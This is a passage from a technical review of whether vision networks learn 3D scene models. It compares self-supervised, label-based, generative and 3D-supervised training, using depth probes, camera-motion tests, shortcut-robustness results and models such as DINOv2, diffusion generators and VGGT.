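Depth and camera motion both seem to be part of a scene model, so this result is hard to reconcile with the expectation that a better loss produces a better one. The two tests may depend on different things, though. A readout can often estimate depth in a room by recognising its contents, since floors, tables and walls tend to be at typical distances. To estimate how a camera has turned, it has to compare the exact positions of things in different frames. Turning a camera without moving it shifts near and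 far points in the same way, so a network can do well on rotation without representing depth. Moving the camera shifts near points more than far ones, so the camera-movement column is probably the better test of geometry. Pixel reconstruction was ahead there too, but only 25.1% of its estimates were within the tolerance.

DINOv2's low score may be due to cropping. Its training rewards matching outputs for different crops of an image, and cropping changes where everything appears in the frame, so the training favours discarding position. But latent prediction from frames scored even lower on rotation, and it does not match crops. Its targets are learned features, which may leave out exact positions. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) describes a general tension in vision transformers between local geometry and the overall meaning of a picture, and names both DINOv2 and latent prediction as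 methods that favour meaning.

Training on clips appears to improve the geometric scores further, but most of the improvement depends on the extra module. When Englert and Dubbelman removed it from the network trained to reconstruct clips, rotation accuracy fell from 90.7 to 84.4, slightly below that of the network trained to reconstruct single frames. The scores for camera movement and tracking also fell below the single-frame network's. So the clips did not make the encoder itself better at these tests. On image tests, the single-frame version of a method scored higher than its clip version in 16 of 18 comparisons.

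### Combining the losses

If each loss preserves something different, combining them might preserve everything. Englert and Dubbelman tested this by adding other losses to DINOv2. Adding pixel reconstruction of single frames slightly improved five of six image scores. ImageNet accuracy rose from 62.2 to 62.8 and indoor depth error fell from 0.97 to 0.95, but depth error on driving scenes rose from 5.91 to 5.97. Adding denoising made most scores worse, and the score for outlining objects fell from 54.7 to 48.9. They don't report camera-motion results for either combination, so we don't know whether a network trained only on single frames can keep DINOv2's strengths and also do well on camera motion.

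An encoder trained with both the DINOv2 loss and clip reconstruction did slightly better on labels and outlines than with either loss alone. In the camera tests, its rotation accuracy with the extra module was 81.6, close to the 90.7 for reconstruction alone. Without the module, however, its accuracy fell to 53.3, compared with 84.4 for an encoder trained only to reconstruct clips. So adding the DINOv2 loss removed much of the information about camera rotation from the encoder, or at least made it harder to read.

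The losses may really conflict, because DINOv2 rewards ignoring the positions that reconstruction needs. Or a base-sized encoder may be too small to satisfy both, in which case a larger one could do better and capacity would be part of the bottleneck. Englert and Dubbelman tested only one encoder size. They also simply added the losses together, and a different weighting might have produced a better compromise.

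The schedule was also short, which may have affected the ranking. Pixel reconstruction improves slowly, and MAE was still getting better after 1,600 passes through its training set. The depth results also look poor in absolute terms. The best error, 0.97 metres, is slightly higher than CLIP's in El Banani and colleagues' test, and they describe CLIP's features as capturing little more than rough regularities such as "floor pixels are close". The two studies used different readouts, so the comparison is only approximate, but all seven networks may have represented depth only crudely.

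None of the seven networks learned from labels, which is the study's biggest gap for the present question. Kinetics-700 labels the action in each clip, so the team could have trained a classifier on the same frames. The study shows that the choice of self-supervised loss matters a great deal, but without that comparison it can't show that labels are worse than the alternatives.

### Classifying by modelling the whole picture

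Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, do compare against ordinary label training. Both of their methods learn from the same pictures with the same labels, but use the labels in opposite directions. An ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of label y given picture x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of a picture given its label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

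p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

Since p(x) is the same for every label, the classifier chooses the label with the largest p(x | y) p(y).

Suppose half of a set of pictures show wineglasses. A tablecloth appears in 95% of the wineglass pictures and 5% of the others, and the outline of a stem appears in 99.9% of the wineglass pictures and 0.1% of the others. For simplicity, assume that the two features are independent within each class. A new picture shows a stem but no tablecloth, like the wineglass on the beach. Then

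p(x | wineglass) = 0.999 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0500

p(x | other) = 0.001 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0010

and the probability of a wineglass is about 98%.

An ordinary classifier that had learned the correct probabilities would give the same answer, but the two models' losses differ in how much they fall when the model learns about the stem. Suppose each model has so far learned only about the tablecloth. On a typical wineglass picture, the ordinary classifier already gives the right label a probability of 0.95, so its loss is 0.05 and learning about the stem can reduce it by no more than that. The generative model's loss, −log p(x | y), includes a term for the stem, which learning about the tablecloth does not reduce. That term is 0.69 if the model still gives the stem a probability of 0.5, and it falls to 0.001 when the model learns that nearly all wineglasses have one.

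For photographs, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. These models do not give p(x | y) directly, so the researchers added noise to the test picture, had the model remove it conditioned on each label in turn, and chose the label with the smallest error. They averaged the error over 100 noise patterns, so even choosing between two labels takes 200 passes through the network. They call this amount of computation impractical at present.

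The table compares ordinary cross-entropy training with the generative classifiers. The "hard" columns give accuracy on the worst-performing group or under new conditions, such as slides from a hospital not in the training set.

| Collection | Cross-entropy, ordinary test | Cross-entropy, hard test | Generative, ordinary test | Generative, hard test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
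| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic text) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on all five hard tests, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. For ordinary cross-entropy on the hardest Waterbirds group, Puli and colleagues reported 70.8%, compared with 32.2% in Li and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues trained their classifiers from scratch and chose training settings without looking at accuracy on the hardest group, which is realistic but makes the task harder. On CelebA, changing the data worked about as well as changing the loss. Sampling the two hair colours equally brought the ordinary method to 68.9% on the hard test, almost level with the generative classifier,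 and gave it a higher accuracy on the ordinary test.

### Rival explanations for the improvement

The image experiments changed the network as well as the loss. The generative classifier was a 395-million-parameter diffusion model built on a U-Net, which gives an output for each position in the picture. The ordinary classifiers were ResNets, and ResNet-50 has only 26 million parameters, so Li and colleagues also tried larger ones. On Waterbirds, models up to ResNet-152 did no better, even with a range of training settings. On the satellite images, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 did not improve on that. Size is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference between the generative and ordinary classifiers, but none of these tests used a U-Net for the ordinary classifier.

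The generative classifiers also had help from an image compressor trained on other pictures. Replacing it with a simple compression method fitted only to the training set lowered accuracy on the hardest Waterbirds group from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still far above 32.2%, but it suggests that the compressor accounted for more than a third of the improvement on Waterbirds. On the other two datasets tested this way, the simple method did slightly better than the trained compressor.

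The cleanest comparison uses text. Li and colleagues trained two language models with the same architecture and size on CivilComments, one to predict the label from the comment and the other, a generative model, to predict the comment from the label. The generative model was more accurate on the hardest group (61.4% against 35.7%) but substantially less accurate on the ordinary test (79.8% against 91.4%).

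Li and colleagues then trained a third model to predict both the comment and its label, which they put at the end of the text. This model also had to account for every word, but its accuracy on the hardest group was only 35.4%. Modeling the whole input was not enough to stop the classifier from using shortcuts as long as it still chose the label with an ordinary cross-entropy loss. The model may have learned features that would have helped it on the hard cases, but they did not probe for them.

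The gradient from an individual comment measures how strongly that comment affects the weights during training. For the ordinary classifier, the gradient from comments that fit the shortcut fell quickly to almost zero, as the theory of gradient starvation predicts. For the generative classifier, it rose slightly over training.

Capacity seems to matter more once the loss has changed. Larger generative classifiers did significantly better on the satellite images and the comments, on both the ordinary and the hard tests. On the tissue slides, a smaller model did better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size, probably because the larger model overfitted. This suggests that asking whether the loss or capacity is the bottleneck may be too simple, since whether extra capacity helps can depend on the loss.

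### When the ordinary classifier does better

Li and colleagues also study a simplified problem that shows when to expect a generative classifier to fail. The label y is +1 or −1. A core feature has mean y and standard deviation σ. A shortcut feature has size B and agrees with the label 90% of the time. There are also 1,024 noise features, which play the same role as the quirks in the 100-picture example.

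Their generative method is linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class. With plenty of data and independent features, the weight on feature i is

wᵢ = (difference between the class averages) / (variance within a class)

If σ is 0.15, the core feature has a weight of 2/0.0225 ≈ 88.9. The shortcut averages 0.8B in one class and −0.8B in the other, with a variance of 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B/0.36B² ≈ 4.4/B. Multiplying this weight by the shortcut's size, B, gives a contribution of about 4.4 in either direction, whatever B is. Making the tablecloth larger or brighter therefore doesn't increase its influence, whereas the max-margin classifier favoured the tablecloth because it was large. When the two features disagree, the core feature contributes about 88.9 and the shortcut about 4.4, so the classification follows the core feature.

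With σ at 0.6, the weight on the core feature falls to 2/0.36 ≈ 5.6. The core feature is now barely stronger than the shortcut, and it varies so much that the classifier gets about 37% of the conflicting cases wrong. A generative classifier gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, which helps only if the feature we want it to use is also the most consistent one. In Li and colleagues' simulations with σ at 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression (a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy) on both normal and conflicting cases.

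Logistic regression also did better when the noise features were too small to help it memorise the exceptions. With large noise features, the generative method did better on both normal and conflicting cases. With intermediate ones, logistic regression did better on normal cases and the generative method on conflicting ones, the pattern Li and colleagues found on CelebA and CivilComments. With σ at 0.15, the generative method needed as few as 16 training examples to put almost no weight on the shortcut, while logistic regression needed thousands.

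All of these tests measure whether a classifier gives the right label when a shortcut fails. Representing the distance to the glass would also help a generative model of wineglass photographs, because distance affects the pixels, even though it doesn't affect the label. These results would look the same whether such a model had learned distance or only the outlines of wineglasses and the patterns of tablecloths.

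### Training on distance instead of category

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the most tightly controlled experiment on labels and spatial targets, in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*. They rendered 1.3 million images, each showing one object at a random position and angle against a random background. The objects came from 548 computer models in 117 categories. Because the rendering program records where everything is, the target for the same image can be the object's category, distance or rotation.

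The experiment trained ResNet-50s on different targets while keeping the images, architecture, capacity and number of updates fixed. The loss formula changed with the target, from cross-entropy for categories to squared error for distances, positions and angles.

They then compared the networks with recordings from four areas along the ventral stream, the part of the monkey visual system usually associated with recognising objects. The neural score measures how well a linear readout of a network's features predicts the recorded cells' activity on new images, with 1 as the best possible score. The behavioural score measures how closely a network's answers in object-recognition tasks resemble primates' answers.

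| Training target | Numbers predicted | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance | 1 | 0.399 | 0.107 |
| Horizontal and vertical position | 2 | 0.405 | 0.072 |
| Rotation | 6 | 0.403 | 0.171 |
| Category | 117 | 0.412 | 0.440 |
| All of these, plus the specific object | 674 | 0.411 | 0.413 |
| Untrained network | – | 0.238 | 0.020 |

A network trained to predict a single distance matched the recordings almost as well as one trained on 117 categories. Xie and colleagues conclude that we should not assume the ventral stream evolved or developed only to recognise objects. The networks' behavioural scores differ far more, but the behavioural test uses categorisation, which favours networks trained on categories.

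If such different tasks lead to the same features, the loss can hardly be what determines whether a network learns about space. Xie and colleagues examined this more directly by comparing the networks with each other, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for this purpose. Let X hold one network's features for a set of images, with one image per row and each column shifted to average zero, and let Y hold the other network's features for the same images. Then

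CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of features are the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if no feature in one is correlated with any feature in the other.

This comparison used the smaller ResNet-18. Networks trained on different targets were very similar in the early and middle layers, often no further apart than networks trained on the same target from different random starting weights. They diverged in the last layers, the rotation networks most of all.

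### What similarity scores can miss

Two networks can have a high CKA without holding the same information, because strong features dominate the score. Suppose two networks share one strong feature, and each also has a weaker feature, with a tenth of the variance, that is unrelated to anything in the other network. Their CKA is about 0.99. If the weaker feature in one network is the distance to the object, a linear probe could read the distance perfectly from that network and not at all from the other.

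Similarly, Shkolnikov compared 28 pairs of published networks and found no detectable relation between their CKA and how much the two networks differed in reading hand angles (rank correlation 0.03). DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 had a CKA of 0.88 but differed by 0.033 in R², while CLIP and a related network, SigLIP 2, had a CKA of only 0.41 but differed by 0.008. But all the networks scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, and a real relation would be hard to see in such a narrow range.

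*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* stresses that similarity scores depend on the test images as well as the layer. Xie and colleagues calculated CKA on rendered images like those in the training set. On further brain recordings from the last area of the ventral stream, made with natural images, the spatially trained networks did significantly worse than the category networks in two comparisons and better in one. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their measures probably miss many of the differences between the networks.

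Their spatial tasks may also require less knowledge of a scene than they seem to. Xie and colleagues scaled every object so that its longest side had the same length, so a network can estimate distance largely from how big the object looks. To do that, it has to separate the object from a random background and measure it, which also helps it recognise the object. Object sizes aren't fixed this way in ordinary photographs, as the doll's-house table shows. It is therefore not very surprising that the distance and category networks developed similar early and middle layers, and we can infer little from the similarity about tasks that require a fuller scene model.

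Their most informative test used linear probes rather than similarity scores. They trained one group of networks to name the category of objects that were always in the centre of the image, and another group to do the same with objects scattered around the frame. A linear probe could read the object's position more accurately from the middle layers of the second group, although one might expect those networks to learn to ignore position because it has nothing to do with the category. Likewise, networks trained only to estimate distance, position or rotation held more information about category in these layers if their training images included all 117 categories rather than just one.

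This weakens a strong version of the case against labels, because a network trained only to name objects learned something about where they were, and how much it learned depended on the training images. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, though, because the probes tested both groups on images with scattered objects, which the networks trained on centred objects had never seen. The loss had its clearest effect at the end of the network. In the last two layers, the networks trained to name scattered objects held less information about position than those trained on centred ones, so a probe of the final features alone would have suggested that training on varied positions made the network discard information about position.

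## What image generators learn from still pictures

Denoising had the worst depth and ImageNet results of the four losses that Englert and Dubbelman tested on single frames. Yet many of the best-known image generators learn by denoising, and their pictures usually look like photographs of solid scenes, with shadows on the ground and near objects covering far ones. These generators are much larger than the networks in that comparison and have learned from far more pictures, usually with captions. If they have a scene model, a generative loss on still pictures may suffice at a large enough scale.

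### Learning by removing noise

Diffusion training starts with an ordinary picture x. A program draws random noise ε of the same size, picks a noise level s between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

xₛ = √(1 − s) · x + √s · ε

The network receives the mixture, the noise level and usually a caption, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. The loss is the squared error

L = ‖ε − ε̂‖²

Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the picture, since removing the noise from the mixture leaves the picture. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time. Many generators, including Stable Diffusion, do this on a compressed version of the picture.

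When s is small, the network only has to remove some grain. When s is large, only the biggest shapes are still visible and the network has to infer the rest. Suppose the noise completely hides a patch of tablecloth beside the wineglass. The patch has a brightness of 0.2 if it is in shadow and 0.8 if it is not. If both are equally likely, the best guess is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.09. If a bright window is still visible on the other side of the glass and makes a shadow 90% likely, the best guess is 0.26 and the error falls to 0.032. So the network can lower its loss by learning how light and shadow are related. Learning about occlusion also helps, because a plate that disappears behind the stem of the glass has to reappear in the right place on the other side.

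Getting shadows right may lower the loss only slightly, though, because a shadow covers a small part of most pictures, and Vakalis's networks failed to learn something that would have lowered their loss only slightly. The loss is also computed only on flat pictures, so a network could reduce it with two-dimensional rules, such as that all the shadows in a picture point roughly the same way, without representing where anything is in space.

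### Depth and shape in the early generators

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested whether the first version of Stable Diffusion represents depth internally, although its training included no depth measurements. They generated pictures in 15 denoising steps and trained linear probes to predict depth from the network's internal activations. The target depths were estimates from another network, MiDaS, so the probes measured agreement with that network and not with a real scene. At the last step the average error was 0.47 on a relative scale, compared with 0.95 for the best probe on an untrained copy of the network. The error had fallen to 0.53 by the fifth step, when the picture still looked like noise to a person, and MiDaS could not estimate depth from the picture until step 11.

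The researchers also changed the network's activations so that the probe would output a different depth map, then let the network finish the picture. The depth of the new pictures differed from the altered map by 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the baseline. This suggests that the network uses the depth information when it generates a picture.

Image generators also have a strong shape bias. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos used three of them to classify the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Imagen followed shape in 99% of its decisions, Stable Diffusion in 93% and Parti in 92%, compared with 96% for people. All three beat ViT-22B, though they were smaller and trained on less data. The generative loss may not be the cause, because Hermann and colleagues found that adding noise to an ordinary classifier's training pictures also raised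 its shape bias, and diffusion training adds noise to every picture.

A recent experiment suggests that networks can learn some 3D structure without a generative loss. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) rendered a red and a blue sphere on a checkered floor from many directions, adjusting the camera so that the spheres' centres stayed at the same two pixels. This left perspective, shading and shadows as the cues to viewing direction. Ding fitted linear readouts of this direction on one set of camera paths and tested them at positions well outside that set. For seven of eight networks, the average error was 6–8°. A small network given measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows matched these readouts near the original paths, but its error outside them was 63°.

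Four of the eight networks were image generators and the other four were DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP. Stable Diffusion 3, a generator, was the only network to do much worse than the rest, with an error of 22°. Ding also edited the direction information inside another generator, PixArt-α, while it was generating an image. The edit changed the objects but did not turn the view, so unlike in the depth experiment, the information that could be read from the network did not control that property of the picture.

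### Asking a generator for a depth map

The strongest evidence for generative training comes from Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*. They instruction-tuned Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, by continuing its training on the original data mixture with a small proportion of vision tasks added. In language models, instruction-tuning is the step that teaches a model to follow requests after it has learned to predict text. The tuned model, Vision Banana, outputs all its results as pictures, including depth and object outlines, rather than through a special output for each task. For example, it may produce a picture in which every skateboard is pure yellow, and a program then turns the colours back into data.

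To get distances in metres, the researchers needed a code that assigns each distance its own colour. They first squeeze the distance d into a number between 0 and 1. With the constants they chose, the formula simplifies to

f = 1 − 1 / (1 + d/10)²

A wineglass 2 metres away gets 0.31 and a wall 10 metres away gets 0.75. The step from 1 metre to 2 changes f by 0.13, but the step from 10 to 11 changes it by only 0.02, so the code is most precise for nearby things. The number f then marks a position on a path that runs from black to white along the edges of the cube of all red, green and blue values. To decode a picture, the program moves each pixel's colour to the nearest point on this path, reads off f and calculates

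d = 10 · (1/√(1 − f) − 1)

The table compares Vision Banana with three specialist depth networks. It gives the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true one.

| Collection | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 | UniK3D | MoGe-2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NYUv2 (indoor) | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.961 |
| iBims-1 (indoor) | 0.934 | – | 0.919 | 0.830 |
| ETH3D (indoor and outdoor) | 0.935 | 0.917 | 0.687 | 0.908 |
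| DIODE (indoor part) | 0.917 | 0.838 | 0.713 | 0.664 |
| KITTI (driving) | 0.915 | 0.953 | 0.812 | 0.629 |
| nuScenes (driving) | 0.643 | – | 0.840 | 0.820 |

Vision Banana averages 0.882 over all six collections, ahead of UniK3D at 0.823. On the four collections for which Depth Anything 3 has results, Vision Banana averages 0.929 and Depth Anything 3 averages 0.918. Without DIODE, Depth Anything 3 would be ahead by about 0.01. Vision Banana is far behind on nuScenes. But its task was also harder than Depth Anything 3's, because only Depth Anything 3 receives the camera's focal length and related settings.

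Vision Banana estimated which way surfaces face slightly better than the best specialist, Lotus-2, with an average error of 18.9° against 19.6°, although Lotus-2 is itself built on an image generator. Vision Banana also still generates images about as well as Nano Banana Pro, the model it was built from. People preferred Vision Banana's images in 53.5% of comparisons for new pictures and 47.8% for edited ones.

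These results show that a general image generator can become an excellent depth estimator. They are harder to use as evidence about learning from still pictures, because the main text does not describe Nano Banana Pro's original training data. That data may have included rendered depth maps, frames from videos or several views of the same scene. Nano Banana Pro also edits pictures, and training for that typically uses pairs of pictures, some of which could show one scene from two positions. Gabeur and colleagues report that all the depth examples used for tuning came from rendering programs, and that none of the tuning data came from the training sets of the test collections. The original training data may still have included those sets.

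### Whether tuning reveals knowledge or adds it

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary representations, which "only needed to be unlocked". They think a little tuning could teach the model the colour code but hardly the layout of the world. They also point out that the model did well on photographs even though it learned about depth only from rendered scenes.

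This second argument is weaker than it looks, because networks that do not generate pictures can do the same. Depth Anything V2 relies on a teacher network that is not an image generator and that learned depth from synthetic data alone. Gabeur and colleagues also do not report applying the same tuning to a network of similar size that was pretrained differently, for example on labels. If such a network did as well, the tuning data or the model's size would be the better explanation.

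In *Iris-Z*, Cañada and Garabito (2026) give some idea of how much tuning matters. They trained openly available FLUX.2 generators to produce a picture and its depth together, then tested them on five depth datasets. They measured error as the average percentage by which the estimated distances were wrong, after fitting the estimates' overall scale and shift to the true distances.

| Model | Tuning frames | Error |
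|---|---:|---:|
| 9-billion-parameter generator, light tuning | 0.2 million | 3.83% |
| The same generator, full tuning | 3.8 million | 3.11% |
| 32-billion-parameter generator, full tuning | 3.6 million | 2.92% |
| MoGe-3, a specialist | – | 3.12% |
| Marigold V2, an earlier converted generator | – | 4.10% |

The generator beat Marigold V2 after training on 200,000 frames that changed only a small set of added weights, which is consistent with much of the knowledge coming from its original training. Using 19 times as many frames and adjusting all the weights cut the error by a further 19%, so the tuning did more than teach an output format. The larger generator reduced the error by another 6%, with slightly fewer frames. This is some evidence that capacity matters, but the two generators also differ in their original training, and Cañada and Garabito did not tune a network without generative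 training for comparison.

There is probably no clean division between tuning that reveals what a generator has already learned and tuning that adds something new. A generator may contain features from which depth is easy to compute, but still need tuning to learn the computation. Even then, the generative loss would have helped, because the later task would need fewer examples.

### Does learning to draw help with questions?

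If generative training builds a scene model, it should also help a network answer questions about space. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning and Reasoning with Geometry* using BAGEL, a model that both answers questions about pictures and generates them. They trained one copy to generate depth maps and another to generate the scene from new viewpoints, each for 6,000 steps. Both copies and the original then received identical training on questions alone. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's final accuracy differed from the original's.

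| Test | Depth maps first | New views first |
|---|---:|---:|
| CV-Bench-3D (depth and distance) | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| DA-2K (which point is nearer) | −2.61 | −3.38 |
| MMSI (camera motion) | −2.70 | −6.76 |
| MindCube (several views) | +0.87 | +2.02 |

The drop on CV-Bench-3D is only about four of 1,200 questions, and the differences on the 74-question camera-motion test are two and five answers. The drop on DA-2K is larger. Overall, learning to generate geometry first did not reliably help, and the small advantage on MindCube appeared while the accuracy of all three models was falling.

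This counts against the simple view that generative training produces a scene model that any later task can use. But BAGEL was already an image generator, so the experiment tested extra training in drawing geometry rather than the value of generative training itself. Yang and colleagues add that the result concerns transfer under their procedure and does not show that the features were worse.

Training on drawing and question answering together worked better. Training the model to generate depth maps, new views or another person's point of view, as well as answer questions, raised accuracy on CV-Bench-3D by 1.50 to 1.67 points. Depth maps gave the largest gain on DA-2K, at 2.08 points, and the two tasks involving new viewpoints raised MindCube accuracy by more than 2 points. On camera motion, generating new views helped but generating depth maps hurt. So the benefit depended on how closely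 the drawing task resembled the questions. All of these drawing tasks also used depth measurements or several views of a scene, which ordinary captioned photographs do not provide.

Their final model could also generate a depth map before answering and take measurements from it, which raised its accuracy on DA-2K from 71.7% to 94.9%. The network could evidently generate correct depth for questions it got wrong when answering directly. Zou and Marttinen found something similar with probes. This may explain why generative training can improve a network's features without improving its answers.

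In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of a model that could already draw by starting from a language model with no visual training and feeding it raw pixels. In frozen probes, adding image generation to question-answering training improved the features for recognising objects, outlining them and estimating depth. Whether the answers improved depended on how the network was organised. The table shows average accuracy on questions that depend on visual detail or spatial layout.

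| Network design | Questions only | Questions and generation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text and all pictures share the same layers | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| All pictures have separate layers from text | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| Only pictures being generated have separate layers | – | 62.4 |

When everything shared the same layers, adding the questions made the generated pictures worse. Giving all pictures separate layers improved the drawing but made the answers worse. Giving separate layers only to the pictures being generated avoided both problems, though this version also spent part of its training reconstructing partly hidden pictures. The network's design therefore partly determined whether a useful loss led to better answers, which would not be expected if the loss were the only bottleneck.

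With that third design, Wu and colleagues added generation tasks about 3D space, such as drawing the view after a camera movement. Scores rose on eight of nine spatial tests, and the average across all nine rose from 57.2 to 59.0.

In these comparisons, the jointly trained networks also saw more pictures. Wu and colleagues controlled for this by using the same extra geometry diagrams to train networks either to draw and edit them or to describe them in words. Accuracy on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, was 59.9% without the diagrams, 63.6% with describing and 65.4% with drawing. Drawing also did better than describing on two broader mathematics tests, but slightly worse on a second geometry test. This is good evidence that the training task can matter when the pictures stay the same, though the advantage may not carry over from diagrams to photographs.

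### Light, shadows and perspective

A network with an accurate scene model should be able to draw consistent light and perspective, so a generator's mistakes in these are informative too. In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) had 16 generators insert matte grey spheres into photographs of rooms lit by a flash from known directions. The shading on a sphere shows where the generator placed the light. The median error in light direction ranged from 11.4° for FLUX.1 Fill to 34.8° for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

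The generators use the lighting in the photograph, but fairly roughly. Most of them also changed the light correctly between two spheres in different parts of the room, which simple matching to the surroundings would not easily explain. They did worst when the light came from above and behind, with a typical error of 42°, and they tended to draw the light as coming from too near the front.

Neither newer nor larger generators were more accurate. The three versions of FLUX.2, with 4, 9 and 32 billion parameters, had median errors of 16.7°, 15.7° and 15.8°. Capacity seems unlikely to be the bottleneck here. Giroux and colleagues suspect developers train generators to make attractive pictures more than physically accurate ones, and earlier studies suggest people often miss lighting errors of up to 30° or 40°.

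Shadows allow a more direct comparison between image generators and networks that answer questions. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) digitally removed an object's shadow from each of 458 photographs and asked vision-language models whether it should fall to the left, to the right or towards the viewer. Nineteen open models with 2 to 78 billion parameters averaged 35.6%, where guessing gives 33.3%. The best commercial model scored 50.8% and people scored 85.7%. FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor, then drew the missing shadows, and three annotators judged the direction correct in 85.9% of the scenes. When the open models were shown these edited images, their average rose to 58.9%, because they only had to read the direction of a visible shadow.

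Morita and colleagues attribute the gap to the training objective. A network trained to reconstruct pictures has to place shadows consistently with the light, while one trained to produce text about pictures rarely has to. Model size is an unlikely explanation, since even the 78-billion-parameter model failed. But the image editor also learned from different pictures and has a different design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss. Shadow direction is also only a small part of a scene, and a network could get it right by copying the direction of nearby shadows.

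Perspective errors are harder to explain away because they break rules that hold in every photograph. Parallel edges of a building should appear to meet at a single vanishing point. *ControlVP* (2025) documents inconsistent vanishing points in pictures from several generators and corrects them by adding a loss term that compares a picture's edges with the correct perspective. Mirrors are a harder test because a reflection shows the scene from another viewpoint. *Fill My Mirror* (2026) calls physically consistent reflections an unsolved challenge for current generators. Its method uses the scene's geometry to calculate what the mirror should show and requires the generator to follow the result. The reflections improve as the geometry becomes more accurate.

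## Training networks to predict 3D structure

The image generators drew better reflections when a program gave them the geometry of the scene. Researchers can also train a network to predict the geometry itself, using depth and camera positions as targets. If networks learn little about scenes because labels leave out depth, training on these targets should produce a much better scene model. One network trained this way, VGGT, judges 3D shape as well as people do. But its developers changed the images and the architecture along with the targets, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

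### From two photographs to points in space

Traditional programs reconstruct a scene from photographs in stages. They find points that appear in several pictures, work out where the cameras were, and then triangulate the points' positions. Errors at one stage carry over to the next. *DUSt3R* (Wang, Leroy and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of these stages with a single transformer.

DUSt3R takes exactly two pictures. An encoder processes each one separately, and two decoders then exchange information while they compute a pointmap for each picture, which gives every pixel a position in space. Both pointmaps use the first camera's coordinates, so if both pictures show the same spot on the rim of a wineglass, that spot should get the same position in each. Depth and camera position can be calculated from the pointmaps. For example, aligning two pointmaps of the same picture, one in each camera's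 coordinates, gives the rotation and shift between the cameras.

The training set had 8.5 million pairs of pictures, with true positions from depth sensors, rendering programs and traditional reconstruction. If X̂ is a pixel's predicted position and X its true one, the error is

ℓ = ‖X̂/ẑ − X/z‖

where ẑ and z are the average distances of all predicted and true points from the first camera. Dividing by these averages removes the overall size of the scene, so a doll's-house table and a full-sized one of the same shape have the same target. The loss therefore doesn't penalise the network for an ambiguity that geometry can't resolve.

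### VGGT and its depth loss

*VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to inputs of one to hundreds of pictures. A DINOv2-Large encoder turns each picture into features. Further attention layers alternate between combining information within each picture and across all of them. For each picture, the network outputs a depth map with a confidence value for every pixel, a pointmap, features for tracking points, and nine numbers that describe the camera's position, direction and field of view.

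As Bonnen and colleagues write it out, with C here for the confidence map, the depth loss is

L = Σᵢ ( ‖Cᵢ ⊙ (D̂ᵢ − Dᵢ)‖ + ‖Cᵢ ⊙ (∇D̂ᵢ − ∇Dᵢ)‖ − α log Cᵢ )

The sum is over the pictures, where D̂ᵢ is the predicted depth map of picture i, Dᵢ is the true one, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term is the depth error weighted by confidence. In the second term, ∇ is the change in depth from one pixel to the next, so this term penalises surfaces with the wrong slope and edges in the wrong place. Without the last term, the network could bring the loss to zero by setting its confidence to zero everywhere. The constant α sets how much the loss rewards confidence.

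For a single pixel whose two errors add up to e, the loss is C·e − α log C, which is lowest at C = α/e. Suppose α is 1 and the network's error is 0.1 on the tablecloth and 0.5 on the wineglass, since depth is hard to predict for transparent objects. The best confidence is then 10 for the tablecloth and 2 for the glass. A confidence of 10 for the glass would raise that pixel's loss from 0.31 to 2.70. The network therefore learns to estimate how wrong its predicted depth is likely to be, without being given target confidences.

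The full loss adds up the errors in cameras, pointmaps and tracking. These targets overlap, because a pixel's depth and the camera's position determine where the pixel's point is in 3D. Wang, Chen and colleagues removed one target at a time to test whether the network needs all of them. They also tried two other attention arrangements with the same number of parameters. The table gives the error of the predicted points on ETH3D.

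| Version of VGGT | Error |
|---|---:|
| Full version | 0.709 |
| No depth targets | 0.727 |
| No tracking targets | 0.790 |
| No camera targets | 0.834 |
| Attention across all pictures only | 0.827 |
| Each picture attends only to the others | 1.061 |

Removing the camera targets raised the error by 18%, even though the pointmaps implicitly contain the camera positions. So the choice of targets can matter even when some can be derived from others. But the worst arrangement of attention raised the error by 50%, so the architecture mattered at least as much in this experiment.

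### Matching people on 3D shape

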